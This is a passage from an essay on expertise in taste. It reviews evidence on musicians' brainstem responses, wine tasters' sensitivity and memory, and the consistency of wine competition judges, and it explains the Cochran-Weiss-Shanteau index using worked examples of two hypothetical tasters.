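One explanation of the musicians' advantage is that training sharpens the signal that the ear and lower parts of the brain pass on. Researchers have looked for this in the frequency-following response, a small voltage recorded by electrodes on the scalp. When a sound repeats at a regular rate, groups of neurons fire in step with it, and the voltage traces a rough copy of the sound. Most of the response comes from below the cortex, mainly from the midbrain. Two small studies had reported that the copy was more faithful in musicians, and other researchers had cited them about 1,900 times.

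In *Large-scale multi-site study shows no association between musical training and early auditory...*, Whiteford, Baltzell and colleagues (2025) publicly registered their methods and main analyses, then repeated both experiments in six North American laboratories. Their strictly defined musicians had started by the age of seven, had at least ten years of lessons and still played. The non-musicians had no more than two years of training and no longer performed. Participants watched a silent film while hearing the syllable "da" 6,000 times against a background of other voices, and a Mandarin word with a dipping pitch 4,800 times. The table compares the new results with the original ones; d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and r is a correlation.

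| Reported advantage | Original studies | Whiteford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger response to the higher harmonics of "da" | d = 1.04 | d = 0.02 |
| Response to "da" less disturbed by background voices | d = 1.05 | d = 0.01 |
| Closer tracking of the changing pitch of the Mandarin word | d = 1.11 | d = 0.22 |
| Closer tracking with more years of training | r = 0.46 | r = 0.06 |
| Closer tracking with an earlier start | r = −0.50 | r = −0.03 |

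None of the new effects was statistically significant, although the new analyses used between 145 and 266 people and the original ones between 16 and about 30. The response weakened with age, as earlier research had found, so the equipment could detect at least some effects. For most comparisons, the data moderately supported the view that there is no effect. The group difference in pitch tracking remains undecided, although any real difference is probably small.

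The same musicians were much better than the non-musicians at a listening task. Each participant heard a melody twice, then a third melody, and said whether the third was the same. On a score similar to d′, the musicians' average was 1.63 standard deviations higher. If scores followed a bell curve, the typical musician would beat about 95 per cent of the non-musicians. Yet people who did well on this test did not have stronger early responses than people who did badly.

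Together, the studies by Micheyl and colleagues and by Whiteford and colleagues suggest that training mainly changes what listeners do with the signal after these early stages. Ten or more years of lessons seem to leave the early signal much the same, so a few hours of practice are unlikely to have improved it in the non-musicians. More plausibly, practice taught them which part of the signal to attend to, how to keep the first tone in mind and how to compare it with the second. This fits the Gibsons' view that beginners already receive more information than they use.

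The inference is indirect, however. Whiteford and colleagues recorded responses to speech and tested memory for melodies, neither of which is a measure of pitch threshold. They also compared people who had chosen to study music with people who had not. Goldstone's review lists experiments in which training changed very early stages of processing, in one case perhaps as early as the inner ear. Most of these experiments involved intensive practice on a single simple task, often a visual one, which may affect stages that music lessons don't.

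There is some evidence of differences at later stages. *Behavioral and electrophysiological findings of central auditory processing in children and adolescents*, a 2026 review, reports that musical training affected several later brain responses to sound. But it draws on only a handful of studies, and they also reported an effect on the response to "da", so it is harder to say which findings would hold up in a larger test. *Auditory Profiles of Classical, Jazz, and Rock Musicians* found that brain responses to changes in a melody differed with the kind of music people had trained in. The groups also differed in other ways, including the age at which they began, so training in a genre may not fully explain the result.

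### What wine tasters gain

Wine experts have a smaller sensory advantage than musicians. In *Wine expertise*, Spence and Wang (2019) conclude from a review of the research that training usually changes what tasters know more than how sensitive they are. They borrow Harry Lawless's list of abilities that might improve: detecting fainter traces of a compound, telling apart qualities or intensities that are easy enough to smell, recognising a characteristic when its surroundings change, and using words reliably.

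There is little evidence that training lowers detection thresholds. In several studies, wine experts were no better than other people at detecting 1-butanol, but tasters don't normally look for this smell in wine. Tempere and colleagues tested experts on ten compounds that do matter in wine, and found a lower threshold for only two. One was diacetyl, a buttery-smelling compound that forms during the making of some white wines and that wine courses teach students to recognise. The other was a mixture of ethylphenols, which a spoilage yeast produces. Experts were no more sensitive to the compound that causes cork taint, possibly because sensitivity to it depends more on genes than on training.

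Discrimination seems to improve somewhat more. Professional tasters could detect lemon in a base of clove at a much lower concentration than other people, a task closer to finding one smell in a complex wine. In 1966 Walk asked 30 people whether two successive sips of white wine were the same. Their performance improved by 9 per cent after only 20 training trials. More recently, members of Oxford University's blind tasting team took an odour version of the triangle test before and after five weeks of training. Their average score rose by 0.63, while that of an untrained control group fell by 1.25. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but two-thirds of it came from the control group's fall, which has no obvious connection with wine training.

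Training may also help tasters focus on one element of a flavour when another changes. When researchers added sugar to simplified wines, the taste influenced experts and trained panellists somewhat less than it did other people. But expertise does not make every sensory category clearer. In another experiment, experts and novices sniffed 18 wines in dark glasses that hid the colour, and sorted them into white, red and rosé. Both groups could identify the whites and reds but not the rosés.

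The advantages are clearer in memory and language. Experts use more specific terms than novices, agree more closely on how to use them, and are better at remembering wine words that are grouped into plausible descriptions of a wine. They are also better at matching wines to written descriptions. In Lawless's study, people experienced in describing wine matched an average of 2.6 out of six correctly, compared with 1.8 for the others and one expected from guessing. In a similar task, formally trained panellists did better than people who had plenty of tasting experience but no such training. This comes close to comparing Ines with Tom, and suggests that training adds something beyond tasting experience.

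Parr and colleagues found that wine experts were better than novices at recognising wine-related odours they had smelled earlier, although their detection thresholds were no lower. The advantage seemed to come more from memory for the smells themselves than from memory for their names. Experts may therefore have much the same sensation as novices but remember it more accurately, which would help them compare wines and might also help them judge wines.

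These comparisons have weaknesses. Researchers disagree about who counts as an expert, and a study may group winemakers, merchants and critics together. Some of the "novices" studied by Parr and colleagues were wine and food students, which may have hidden part of the difference. People with a sharp palate may also be more likely to choose a career in wine. Hayes and Pickering divided 331 drinkers into experts and ordinary consumers, using a questionnaire about involvement with wine. The experts were more likely to be sensitive to a bitter compound called PROP, and this sensitivity is inherited. The questionnaire was a loose way to identify experts, but some people probably do enter the trade partly because they have an unusual sense of smell.

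Whether a taster's greater knowledge counts towards cultivated taste depends on how she uses it. In a free-sorting task, experts tended to group wines by grape variety, and novices by qualities such as sweetness. If Ines recognises a variety, she may use her knowledge to look for a flavour that it often has, or she may assume the flavour is there and so judge the category rather than the wine. Serving her an untypical example that lacks the flavour would help to tell which she is doing, because she will find that it is missing only if she checks.

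### What a gain in discrimination proves

If a taster gets better at telling wines apart blind, and people who drank the same wines without training improved less, conditioning alone can't explain the taster's improvement. Praise may teach Tom to ask for dry wine, and even to say "oak" more often, but it won't by itself teach him to pick the odd glass out of three.

Passing a tasting test is stronger evidence of cultivated taste when fewer untrained drinkers would pass it. Suppose a cultivated taster has a 60 per cent chance of getting at least eight out of 12 right in a triangle test, while someone who perceives no difference has about a 2 per cent chance. After a pass, an observer who started at even odds should put the probability of cultivated taste at 97 per cent. But if one person in five could pass after a year of ordinary drinking, the same result would justify only 75 per cent. The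 experimenter should therefore choose a difference that regular drinkers miss.

A failure is harder to interpret, because perceptual learning is often specific to what people have practised. Practice in judging whether one line is displaced from another often fails to transfer from horizontal to vertical lines. Grimault, Micheyl and colleagues found that pitch training was partly specific to the type of harmonics that listeners had practised with. In a study that Spence and Wang describe, assessors who had trained on beer for two years did no better than novices at telling apart beers that were new to them. A critic may therefore pass a test on Bordeaux and fail one on Burgundy. Varied training helps. Japanese speakers who heard many people say many words, with immediate correction, learned to tell English "r" from "l" and could do so in new cases. Even so, a test result applies to the kinds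 of difference in the test, and a judge of novels or legal briefs will meet many others.

Discrimination also doesn't show which of two things is better. Experts are more sensitive to diacetyl, which smells buttery, and to ethylphenols, which spoilage yeast produces. But a winemaker may want the buttery smell in one wine and avoid it in another, and drinkers may disagree about how much of the yeast's smell counts as a fault. A person could detect both perfectly and have no sensible opinion about either, as with the leather and iron in Hume's cask. Similarly, readers who learn to spot text written by AI may be no better at telling good writing from bad.

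Discrimination supports a claim about taste only if the taster's verdicts also depend on what she has learned to perceive. An experimenter could first find a difference that Ines detects now but missed before her training, then mix pairs of wines that differ in that way into an ordinary blind tasting and ask only for scores. If she consistently scores one version higher than the other, her verdicts depend on something in the wine that she could not detect a year earlier. If she can pick the odd glass every time but still gives both versions the same score, she may have decided that the difference doesn't matter, or she may be scoring by habit. Asking her to explain one of the scores might help, if she can point to something in the glass.

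## Whether experts give the same verdict twice

A high score from Ines is weak evidence that a wine is good if she might give the same wine a low score an hour later. Researchers therefore often treat stability as the most basic requirement of expert judgment. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that being able to reproduce one's own judgments is a necessary condition of expertise. If a judge gives the same wine a gold medal and then a bronze, we know that at least one verdict is wrong without knowing how good the wine is. Experimenters can therefore test stability without an outside criterion, which is a great advantage with wine, because such a criterion is seldom available.

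### How inconsistency limits accuracy

We can think of each score as the sum of two parts. The stable part is the average score that the judge would give the wine over many tastings. The accidental part changes from one tasting to the next and has nothing to do with the wine. If the judge scores the same set of wines twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores, r, estimates how much of the variation in her scores comes from the stable part:

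r = variance of stable part ÷ (variance of stable part + variance of accidental part)

Now suppose that an outside criterion exists, such as the measured amount of a fault in each wine. The accidental part can't help the judge to match it, so

correlation of scores with criterion = √r × correlation of stable part with criterion

If a judge scores the same wines twice and the two sets of scores have a correlation of r, her scores can't correlate with a criterion more closely than √r, because no correlation can exceed 1. With an r of 0.50, the ceiling is about 0.71, however well she understands wine. With an r of 0.90, it is about 0.95.

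The ceiling applies to single scores, and a judge can raise it by tasting each wine several times and averaging the scores. High stability does not guarantee accuracy. Someone who scored wines by the weight of the bottle could reach an r of nearly 1 without knowing which wines were good.

### Three glasses from one bottle

The best-known test of wine judges took place at the California State Fair's large commercial wine competition. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, analysed the results from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four expert judges received a flight, or series, of about 30 wines. The organisers hid triplicates in the flight, each consisting of three glasses poured from the same bottle, so differences between bottles could not explain a change of verdict. They tested between 65 and 70 judges each year.

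About 10 per cent of the judges consistently scored the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10 per cent sometimes gave the same wine a bronze at one tasting and a gold at another. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Hodgson also used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources, and concluded that only about half of the panels had based their awards solely on the wine's quality.

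Robert Ashton's 2012 review of research on wine judges gives a higher figure, with judges awarding identical medals about 18 per cent of the time. The two figures are compatible if one is a share of judges and the other a share of occasions. Suppose 100 judges each taste three wines three times, which makes 300 sets of three glasses. Only ten judges give matching medals for all three of their wines, which makes 30 matching sets. The other 90 judges give matching medals in 24 of their 270 sets. Then 10 per cent of the judges are consistent throughout, but 54 of the 300 sets, or 18 per cent, have matching medals.

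A judge would sometimes give all three glasses the same result by chance. If he chose at random among no award, bronze, silver and gold, this would happen about 6 per cent of the time. If he still chose at random but gave no award to half the wines, bronze to a quarter, silver to a fifth and gold to the rest, it would happen about 15 per cent of the time. So 18 per cent might be only a little better than chance, depending on how often the judges gave each medal. The greater consistency about disliked wines may mean that judges find faults easier to recognise than merits, but a judge who rejects many wines will also often reject the same wine again by chance.

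The competition's chief judge, Pucilowski, supported the research and accepted its general result. In *Observations on Wine Judging* (Pucilowski, 2019), he told fellow judges that after eight to ten years of testing, "you are NOT that consistent", and he included himself. The State Fair once required its judges to pass a qualification exam but has since dropped it. Pucilowski explained that the exam tested only consistency, and he doubted whether anyone could test for being a good judge.

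### Consistent one year, ordinary the next

If some judges could repeat their verdicts year after year, the competition could have found them and invited them back. But Hodgson told The Observer in 2013 that the judges who were consistent one year were ordinary the next (quoted in Improbable Research's *Judging and whining about the judging of wine*, 2013). We would expect this if their consistency had been luck. If seven of 68 judges pass in one year and every judge has a one in ten chance of passing in any year, then on average fewer than one of the seven will pass again, and there is nearly an even chance that none will.

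But a similar result could occur if some judges were steadier than others. Suppose a fifth of the judges have a 30 per cent chance of passing each year and the rest have a 5 per cent chance. Overall, 10 per cent will pass, and the steadier judges will make up 60 per cent of that group. Four out of five of those who pass one year will still fail the next, even though the steadier judges are six times as likely to pass as the others. If seven judges passed each year and all of them returned, three year-to-year comparisons would produce about four repeat passes on these assumptions and about two if passing were pure luck. The two explanations would be hard to tell apart with numbers this small. Hodgson's remark is good evidence against choosing judges on a single year's results, but much weaker evidence that judges don't differ.

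A better test needs to allow for luck from the start. In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, Hodgson and Cao (2013) proposed a test that required judges to give similar awards to identical wines. They defined "similar" in several ways, letting the awards spread over more or fewer neighbouring categories, and calculated the chance of passing by luck under each definition. Someone choosing at random among ten equally likely categories would give three glasses the same award 1 per cent of the time, awards within two neighbouring categories 6 per cent of the time, and awards within four neighbouring categories 29 per cent of the time.

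Few judges at a major competition passed Hodgson and Cao's test, and Hodgson and Cao concluded that competitions do not provide reliable recommendations. Many of the judges who failed had vast experience in the wine industry, so a long career is poor evidence of stability.

### Australian tasters and other professions

In *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, Gawel and Godden (2008) studied a much larger group, 571 people who took an advanced course at the Australian Wine Research Institute over 15 years. Three-quarters were winemakers, and most of the others were wine traders or researchers. They scored the overall quality of wines on a 20-point scale, in large flights of particular varieties and styles that included hidden duplicates. The tasters knew they were being evaluated, but not which wines were used to evaluate them.

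Gawel and Godden measured stability by the correlation between the two sets of scores, the absolute difference between scores for the same wine, and how often both scores fell in the same quality category. These measures can conflict. Suppose Ines gives three wines 12, 15 and 18 points, then 14, 17 and 20 the second time. Her ranking is the same and the correlation is perfect, but each score has risen by two points. Tom gives the same wines 15, 16 and 15, then 16, 15 and 15. His scores change by less than a point on average, but only because he gives every wine nearly the same score, and the correlation is negative.

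Most of the Australian tasters were consistent when measured by the size of the differences, and most of them, unlike Tom, were consistent while using a wide range of scores. When measured by correlation, two-thirds showed statistically significant stability for red wines and half for whites. The mean correlations were 0.45 for reds and 0.35 for whites, which limited accuracy to at most about 0.67 and 0.59. Performance did not change systematically over the 15 years.

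These results are less discouraging than Hodgson's, partly because the studies measured consistency differently. Hodgson required a judge to stay within one medal group across three glasses. A judge could fail that test through a small change in score, by rating a wine just above the line for silver and then just below it. A correlation can stay high despite such small changes.

Ashton's review combined Gawel and Godden's results with those of other studies, including work by Brien and colleagues and by Lawless and colleagues, and found a mean of 0.50 for wine judges. The means in six other professions ranged from 0.70 to 0.91. On these figures, half of the variation in a typical wine judge's scores is due to chance, compared with between 9 and 30 per cent in the other professions.

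Some of this gap may come from differences in what the experts judge. A correlation between repeated ratings is higher when the things judged differ widely, because the same amount of random variation matters less. Doctors rating the severity of illnesses that range from colds to pneumonia will repeat their ratings more easily than tasters scoring 20 Chardonnays of similar quality. A fair comparison between professions would need cases that are equally hard to tell apart, and it isn't obvious how to match wines with medical records in this way. The gap is still wide enough to make wine judges look unusually inconsistent.

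Averaging helps a great deal. In the work by Lawless and colleagues, single judges had a correlation of about 0.53 with their own earlier scores, while their panel's average reached 0.90. For the average of k equally reliable scores that share the same stable part, the standard formula is

r of average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When r is 0.53, combining eight scores is enough to reach 0.90. Combining three would raise the Australian tasters' figures from 0.45 to 0.71 for reds and from 0.35 to 0.62 for whites. When Gawel and Godden combined the scores of three tasters, consistency improved for reds, but the trend was less clear for whites. They thought this justified the small panels used in Australian competitions.

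But we can't tell from a panel's stability whether Ines or Tom has a cultivated taste. Averaging reduces the variation particular to each judge and leaves whatever the judges have in common, which might be finer perception or a preference they all learned in the same place. A panel of eight people conditioned to like oak could prefer it very consistently.

### A rating as one draw

Jeffrey Bodington, who has taken the qualifying class for State Fair judges, treats a rating as a single draw from a range of ratings the judge might have given. The range depends on both the judge and the wine. On this view, how widely the possible ratings spread matters more than whether a judge is consistent.

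Bodington's *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017) examined four tastings that included hidden repeats. Perfect consistency was rare, but each judge's ratings of the same wine were closer together than chance would likely produce. About a third of the judges came within one rank of perfect consistency and two-thirds within two ranks, which a test that counts only exact matches would miss.

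Bodington's *A maximum entropy estimate of uncertainty about a wine rating* (2023) reports that when a State Fair judge rates the same wine repeatedly within a flight, the standard deviation averages about 1.3 categories on a ten-category scale. The scale runs from No Award through Bronze−, Bronze and Bronze+ to Gold+. If the ratings follow a bell curve, two ratings of the same wine by the same judge should match exactly about one time in five. They should differ by at least three categories, the distance from Silver to Gold, about one time in six.

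In an ordinary competition, each judge rates each wine once, so nobody can observe the spread directly. Bodington's method for estimating it starts by treating the ten categories as equally likely, at 10 per cent each. After n ratings, this even distribution has a weight of 1/(1 + n), and the observed ratings have the remaining weight. A single rating of Gold− therefore makes that category 55 per cent likely and each of the others 5 per cent.

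Bodington found this result implausible because it makes No Award as likely as Gold on a second tasting, whereas judges' repeated ratings tend to cluster. He replaced it with a bell-shaped distribution, using the average spread of 1.3 categories. When he tested this approach on South African wines that judges had tasted three times, it produced less than a quarter of the error from using the observed ratings alone.

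An average spread may describe few actual judges. *The latent distribution of a rating observed* (2022) showed that the pattern of ratings 72 judges gave to triplicates varied from judge to judge. In *Rate the Raters* (2021), Bodington estimated from 54 judges' ratings of 2,811 wines that about 10 per cent of judges gave ratings indistinguishable from random ones. But that analysis relied on correlations between judges, not on repeat tastings, so a judge with steady but eccentric opinions could look random, as either of Sancho's kinsmen might have before anyone emptied the cask.

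Stability may also depend on the kind of wine. *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine* describes a blind tasting in which members of the American Association of Wine Economists tasted one Sauvignon Blanc and one Pinotage three times each, and five other wines of each variety once. The hypothesis was that people who scored the repeated wine reliably would also be reliable on the others. The results largely supported it for Sauvignon Blanc, but only slightly for Pinotage. A taster who scores one wine consistently may therefore be much less dependable on another, just as discrimination learned on one set of beers may not carry over to new ones.

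### One recording, heard three times

In 1977 the German radio station WDR 3 invited listeners to compare three performances of an excerpt from Bruckner's Fourth Symphony, naming Karl Böhm, Leonard Bernstein and Herbert von Karajan as the conductors. The station played the same recording each time. Of the 536 people who telephoned, 82 per cent reported differences. People who heard a difference may have been more likely to call, so the broadcast could not show how common the mistake was.

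In *The Repeated Recording Illusion* (2017), Anglada-Tort and Müllensiefen tested the idea in the laboratory on 72 university students, some of whom had six to eight years of musical training. The students heard two recordings three times each: the end of a symphony and a live performance of "Jailhouse Rock" by Elvis Presley. The experimenters told them that the performances were by different conductors or different Elvis impersonators. Before each hearing, most students read a short text that presented the performer as having low, medium or high prestige. The students then rated the performance on ten scales, including pitch accuracy, tempo and overall quality.

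Asking whether the recordings were identical would have given the trick away, so the experimenters inferred the answer from what the students wrote, and used ratings to settle some unclear cases. They excluded a few students whose comments were too ambiguous, leaving 69 for each piece. Of these, 81 per cent believed they had heard different versions of the Presley song, and 86 per cent believed it of the Bruckner. Three-quarters believed it of both pieces, and only six students recognised that the recordings were identical in both cases. Counting only those who described a specific difference in writing lowers the figures to 54 per cent for Presley and 61 per cent for Bruckner. One student called a performance more aggressive than the previous one and thought the tempo was faster.

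Musicians were as likely to be fooled as other students. This is surprising given their much finer pitch thresholds, but hearing a small difference between tones is a different task from recognising that two long passages are identical. The students' training was also modest, and Anglada-Tort and Müllensiefen suggested testing leading professionals and critics. Among the personality traits they measured, neuroticism best predicted being fooled, followed by openness to experience. Measures of suggestibility did not predict it.

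The students who believed the performances were different rated the same recording more highly when they had just read the high-prestige text, and this was true for both pieces. They also rated the Presley recording more highly on the second and third hearings than on the first, but there was no such effect for the Bruckner. Prestige can't account for the whole illusion, however, because nine of 12 students who read neutral texts about Presley's and Bruckner's lives also believed the performances were different.

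A more serious limitation is that the experimenters had told everyone to expect three performances. A student who heard no difference might have assumed there was one and tried hard to find it. Competition judges are in a similar position, since they normally expect each glass in a flight to contain a different wine. The experiment also can't show whether the students heard a difference or only came to believe there was one. Anglada-Tort and Müllensiefen proposed having listeners rate how different two performances are, when only some pairs differ. That would also separate musicians who hear real differences from those who report differences whether or not they exist, as d′ does for Ines and Tom with oak.

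### Steady for the wrong reasons

Judges can repeat a verdict because they remember it. Hiding duplicates among 30 wines makes this difficult, but a critic who reads the same poem twice in one afternoon will recognise it and may defend her earlier opinion. Waiting a year would weaken the memory, but a change of verdict might then reflect a real change in taste, like the move from Ovid to Horace that Hume thought natural. An experimenter could instead disguise the work. The repeated recordings suggest that a false description is enough to stop many people recognising a piece of music, though the description may also alter their verdict.

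Coarse scales also make judges look more consistent. If Tom approves nine wines in ten regardless of what is in the glass, he will repeat his verdict 82 per cent of the time. Judges with a 100-point scale may use only a few of the points, which also makes a judge's repeated scores more likely to match by chance. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, describes a competition with 8,400 ratings in which scores clustered just below the thresholds for medals. In another, they clustered at nearly every multiple of five.

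A fixed preference can produce very stable scores. Suppose Tom gives dry wines an average of 16 points and sweet wines an average of 12, with random variation of about one point either way. If he scores a set that is half dry and half sweet on two occasions, the correlation between his scores will be about 0.80, well above the professional average for wine. If the wines are all dry, it will be zero. He could reach 0.80 by noticing only sugar. Ines might reach only 0.50 on a difficult set of similar dry wines, and she would look much worse than Tom unless someone checked which wines each of them tasted.

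Such preferences can affect ratings even in a blind tasting. Bodington notes that the State Fair's printed forms list each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar beside the space for its rating. If the form showed the same details for two glasses of one wine, a judge with strong opinions about sugar could give both the same rating just by reading it.

Colour may have had a similar influence in Australia. Gawel and Godden suggested that tasters were more consistent on reds because they could use the wine's darkness as a clue to its quality. The clue is reasonable, since intense colour tends to go with flavour and other desirable characteristics. But the colour stays much the same from one glass to the next, so a taster who relied on it could easily repeat his scores whatever he tasted. Serving the wines in dark glasses would test this. If stability on reds fell to the level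 for whites, colour would probably be responsible for the difference. Gawel and Godden also found that 64 per cent of tasters discriminated better among reds than among whites, but colour could have helped with that too.

Skilled judges can also give inconsistent verdicts. In a long flight, judges get tired, and the taste of one wine carries over into the next. Judges have told Bodington that they are tempted to overrate a dry, acidic wine after several sweeter, more alcoholic ones because it is refreshing. Wine also changes with air and temperature, so the third glass from a bottle may not taste like the first. Training might make the order of tasting matter more. Bodington cites an experiment by Mantonakis and colleagues in which people who knew more about wine were more likely to favour the first and last wines in a sequence.

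Shorter flights would help to separate the judge's limitations from the effects of the tasting conditions. If Ines's correlation rose from 0.45 in a flight of 30 to 0.75 in a flight of six similar wines, the long flight would have hidden some of her ability. The medals she awarded in the long flight would still be unreliable, and a winemaker who entered that competition would have good reason to complain.

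Hodgson tested competition judges, and Gawel and Godden tested people who mostly worked in the wine trade, so their results can't show how much more consistent these experts are than regular drinkers. A correlation of 0.45 would help identify trained taste only if people who had drunk the same wines for years without lessons averaged less, say 0.10.

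## An index that combines discrimination with stability

A judge who gives every wine 7 points repeats every score perfectly but never tells one wine from another. A judge who picks numbers at random might give four wines 8, 2, 9 and 4, which looks like discrimination, but then give the same wines 3, 6, 5 and 7 when they are served again. Judges can also make their scores easier to repeat by using only two or three points of the scale, but this hides differences between wines.

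Scoring well on both discrimination and stability is much harder than scoring well on either alone. In 2002 and 2003, the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau published work that proposed measuring the two together. They compared an expert to a measuring instrument. A good thermometer gives different readings at different temperatures and the same reading whenever the temperature is the same, and we can check this without knowing the true temperature.

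### Calculating the index

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index is a ratio:

CWS = mean square between items ÷ mean square between repeats of the same item

A mean square is a kind of average squared difference. Suppose Ines tastes four wines twice and scores them out of ten each time. She gives wine A a 7 and an 8, wine B two 5s, wine C a 3 and a 4, and wine D two 9s.

1. Her average scores for the wines are 7.5, 5, 3.5 and 9, and her overall average is 6.25.
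2. The squared distances of the four averages from 6.25 add up to 18.25. Multiplying by two, because she tasted each wine twice, and dividing by three, one less than the number of wines, gives 12.17. This is her discrimination.
3. Her two scores differ by a point for wine A and for wine C, so each of these scores is half a point from the wine's average. The squared distances add up to 1. Dividing by four, because each of the four wines has one repeat, gives 0.25. This is her inconsistency.
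4. Her index is 12.17 ÷ 0.25, or 48.7.

For the judge who scores at random, discrimination is 3.00 and inconsistency is 8.25, so the index is about 0.4. For the judge who gives everything 7, both are zero. The index is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so an analyst has to deal with such a judge separately.

Random scoring makes the two mean squares equal on average, so an index near 1 is no better than guessing. In a small tasting, however, a random scorer can get a much higher index by luck. With four wines tasted twice, and scores that follow a bell curve, a random scorer would exceed 6.6 about one time in 20 and reach 48.7 less than one time in 500.

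The index is closely related to r, the correlation between a judge's two sets of scores. With two tastings and a large number of wines,

CWS ≈ (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)

Ashton found an average r of 0.50 for wine judges, which corresponds to an index of about 3. The averages for the six other professions correspond to indexes between 6 and 21. Ines's index of 48.7 is therefore far better than we should expect from a real wine judge.

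The index and the correlation differ when all of a judge's scores shift by the same amount. Ines scored each of three wines two points higher the second time, so the correlation was perfect. Her index would be only 9, however, because the rise counts as inconsistency.

Like a correlation, the index depends on which wines the judge tastes. Tom noticed only sugar, but his r of 0.80 on a mixture of dry and sweet wines gives an index of about 9, while Ines's r of 0.50 on similar dry wines gives only 3.

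### When the judge follows the label

Suppose Tom scores the same four wines as Ines, with the bottles in view. Wines A and B have the label of an estate his wine club admires, while C and D have a supermarket's label. Tom gives the estate's wines high scores and the supermarket's wines low scores. His index is 54.7, higher than hers, although he has paid no attention to the wine itself.

The experimenter can detect this by swapping the labels before the second tasting. Tom follows the labels, so his score for each wine changes from 9 to 4 or from 4 to 9.

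| Judge | Wine A | Wine B | Wine C | Wine D | Between wines | Between repeats | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 7, 8 | 5, 5 | 3, 4 | 9, 9 | 12.17 | 0.25 | 48.7 |
| Tom, same labels | 9, 9 | 9, 8 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 13.67 | 0.25 | 54.7 |
| Tom, labels swapped | 9, 4 | 9, 4 | 4, 9 | 4, 9 | 0 | 12.50 | 0 |

After the swap, Tom's average for every wine is 6.5, so his discrimination between wines and his index are both zero. He gave a 9 all four times he saw the estate label and a 4 all four times he saw the supermarket label. Ines's index would still be about 48.7 if she judged only the wine.

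A high index thus shows that a judge responds steadily to something that accompanies each wine. It can't show what that is unless the experimenter has separated the possible causes. Labels are easy to swap between bottles, as in some of the experiments on real judges, but sugar is harder to separate from the wine. If Tom scored the wines by sweetness alone, swapping the labels would leave his index as high as before. To detect this, the experimenter would have to suspect that Tom was responding to sugar and then give him wines with equal amounts of it.

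### Mental arithmetic and golf

In 2009, researchers tested the index on two tasks with known right answers. They ranked people by the index, calculated without those answers, and by average error. If the index measures skill, people with a high index should make small errors, so the correlation between the rankings should be negative.

Twenty college students in Los Angeles added and multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads. Each pair appeared on a screen for three seconds for addition or five for multiplication, and students had 30 seconds to answer. Each operation had three levels of difficulty, with 64 problems at each level, and students saw every problem twice. The rank correlation between index and error was −0.46, or −0.50 without one student whose index was much higher than anyone else's. One of the most successful students had indices between 3 and 41 on the six types of problem.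 One of the least successful had indices between 1.0 and 2.4, not far from what random answers would produce.

The index correlated much more closely (rank correlation 0.86) with a looser measure of accuracy, the correlation between a student's answers and the right ones. Someone whose answers are always 10 per cent too high makes sizeable errors, but those answers still rise and fall with the right ones. The index can't detect such a constant error. Similarly, a judge who scores every wine two points too high will have the same index as one who doesn't, but will award more gold medals.

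In the golf experiment, 12 experienced players each putted 42 times towards a target marked on a flat mat, from 1.2, 1.4 or 1.5 metres away. Only four of the 504 putts stopped on the target. The researchers calculated the index from how far the ball travelled, without using the distance to the target. A good player should send the ball farther when the target is farther away, and about the same distance on each attempt from the same place. The rank correlation between the index and error was −0.676 this time.

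The researchers also ranked people by how close their responses came to the group's average. This predicted error better than the index did on both tasks. Distance from the average correlated with error at 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.888 for golf. Most participants were reasonably good at the tasks and were trying for the same result, which helps explain why agreement tracked accuracy.

Both groups were small. With 12 golfers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to −0.9, and with 20 students, from about zero to −0.75. A more important limitation for judging taste is that everyone in these experiments knew what they were trying to do. A golfer with a steady stroke who aimed at the wrong mark would have had a high index and a large error. None of the golfers did this, but Tom does the equivalent when he scores the label.

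### Experts, beginners and irrelevant features

Supporters of the index regard a high score as necessary but not sufficient for expertise. They have acknowledged since 2003 that a person can score high by responding consistently to an irrelevant feature. An analyst therefore needs some knowledge of the field to choose what to measure. In research on air traffic control, for example, the analysts eventually settled on the time aircraft took to pass through a controller's sector.

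Even a skilled judge can't be expected to get a high index unless the wines differ in quality. Suppose four wines are equally good, and an excellent judge scores each one twice, giving 8 and 8, 8 and 7, 7 and 8, and 8 and 8. The index is only 0.67, because there was no difference in quality to detect. An experimenter has to know that the wines differ before concluding that a judge lacks skill.

The index also requires repeatable behaviour that an analyst can express in numbers, under much the same conditions for every candidate. Its supporters say it can't assess the quality of an actor's performance or an artist's work. It could still assess a critic who scores recordings of performances, as long as the critic doesn't recognise a repeated recording.

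Several studies have found that the index rises with skill. In a simulation of air traffic control, Shanteau and colleagues found in 2005 that the index fell when controllers had more aircraft to handle. It also continued to rise during training after accidents had stopped falling, so it may reveal improvements that do not show up in a count of serious mistakes. Williams, Haslam and Weiss asked people to judge patients' risk of arm disorders, and professional ergonomists scored higher than ergonomics students or members of other professions who regularly make such judgments.

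Other results were less favourable. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups did not differ significantly on the index, and flight experience was unrelated to it. Flying may teach people less about weather risks than pilots suppose. Another possible explanation is that a geography student who has never flown could also rate thunderstorms as dangerous and clear skies as safe, and do so just as consistently as a pilot. To separate the groups, the scenarios would have to differ in ways that matter to pilots but that other people overlook. A tasting meant to distinguish Ines from Tom needs wines chosen on the same principle.

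Irrelevant features can also be useful in a test. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* (2002) applied the index to data from three earlier studies. The index detected differences in expertise between groups of auditors, and subtle distinctions between specialist agricultural judges. In a study of personnel selection, irrelevant attributes were more informative than relevant ones. One possible explanation is that both beginners and experts notice relevant attributes, such as a job applicant's qualifications, but beginners are also swayed by attributes they should ignore.

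For wine, an experimenter could therefore calculate two indices from a tasting with swapped labels, one with the scores sorted by wine and the other with them sorted by label. A trained judge should have a high index for wine and an index well below 1 for labels. If Ines gave her scores from the table despite the swap, each label would get 25 points in total, and her index for labels would be 0. Tom's index would be 0 for wine and, because his score for a label never varies, infinite for labels. The experimenter could thus use the same scores to test three of the four markers, namely discrimination, stability and resistance to an irrelevant cue.

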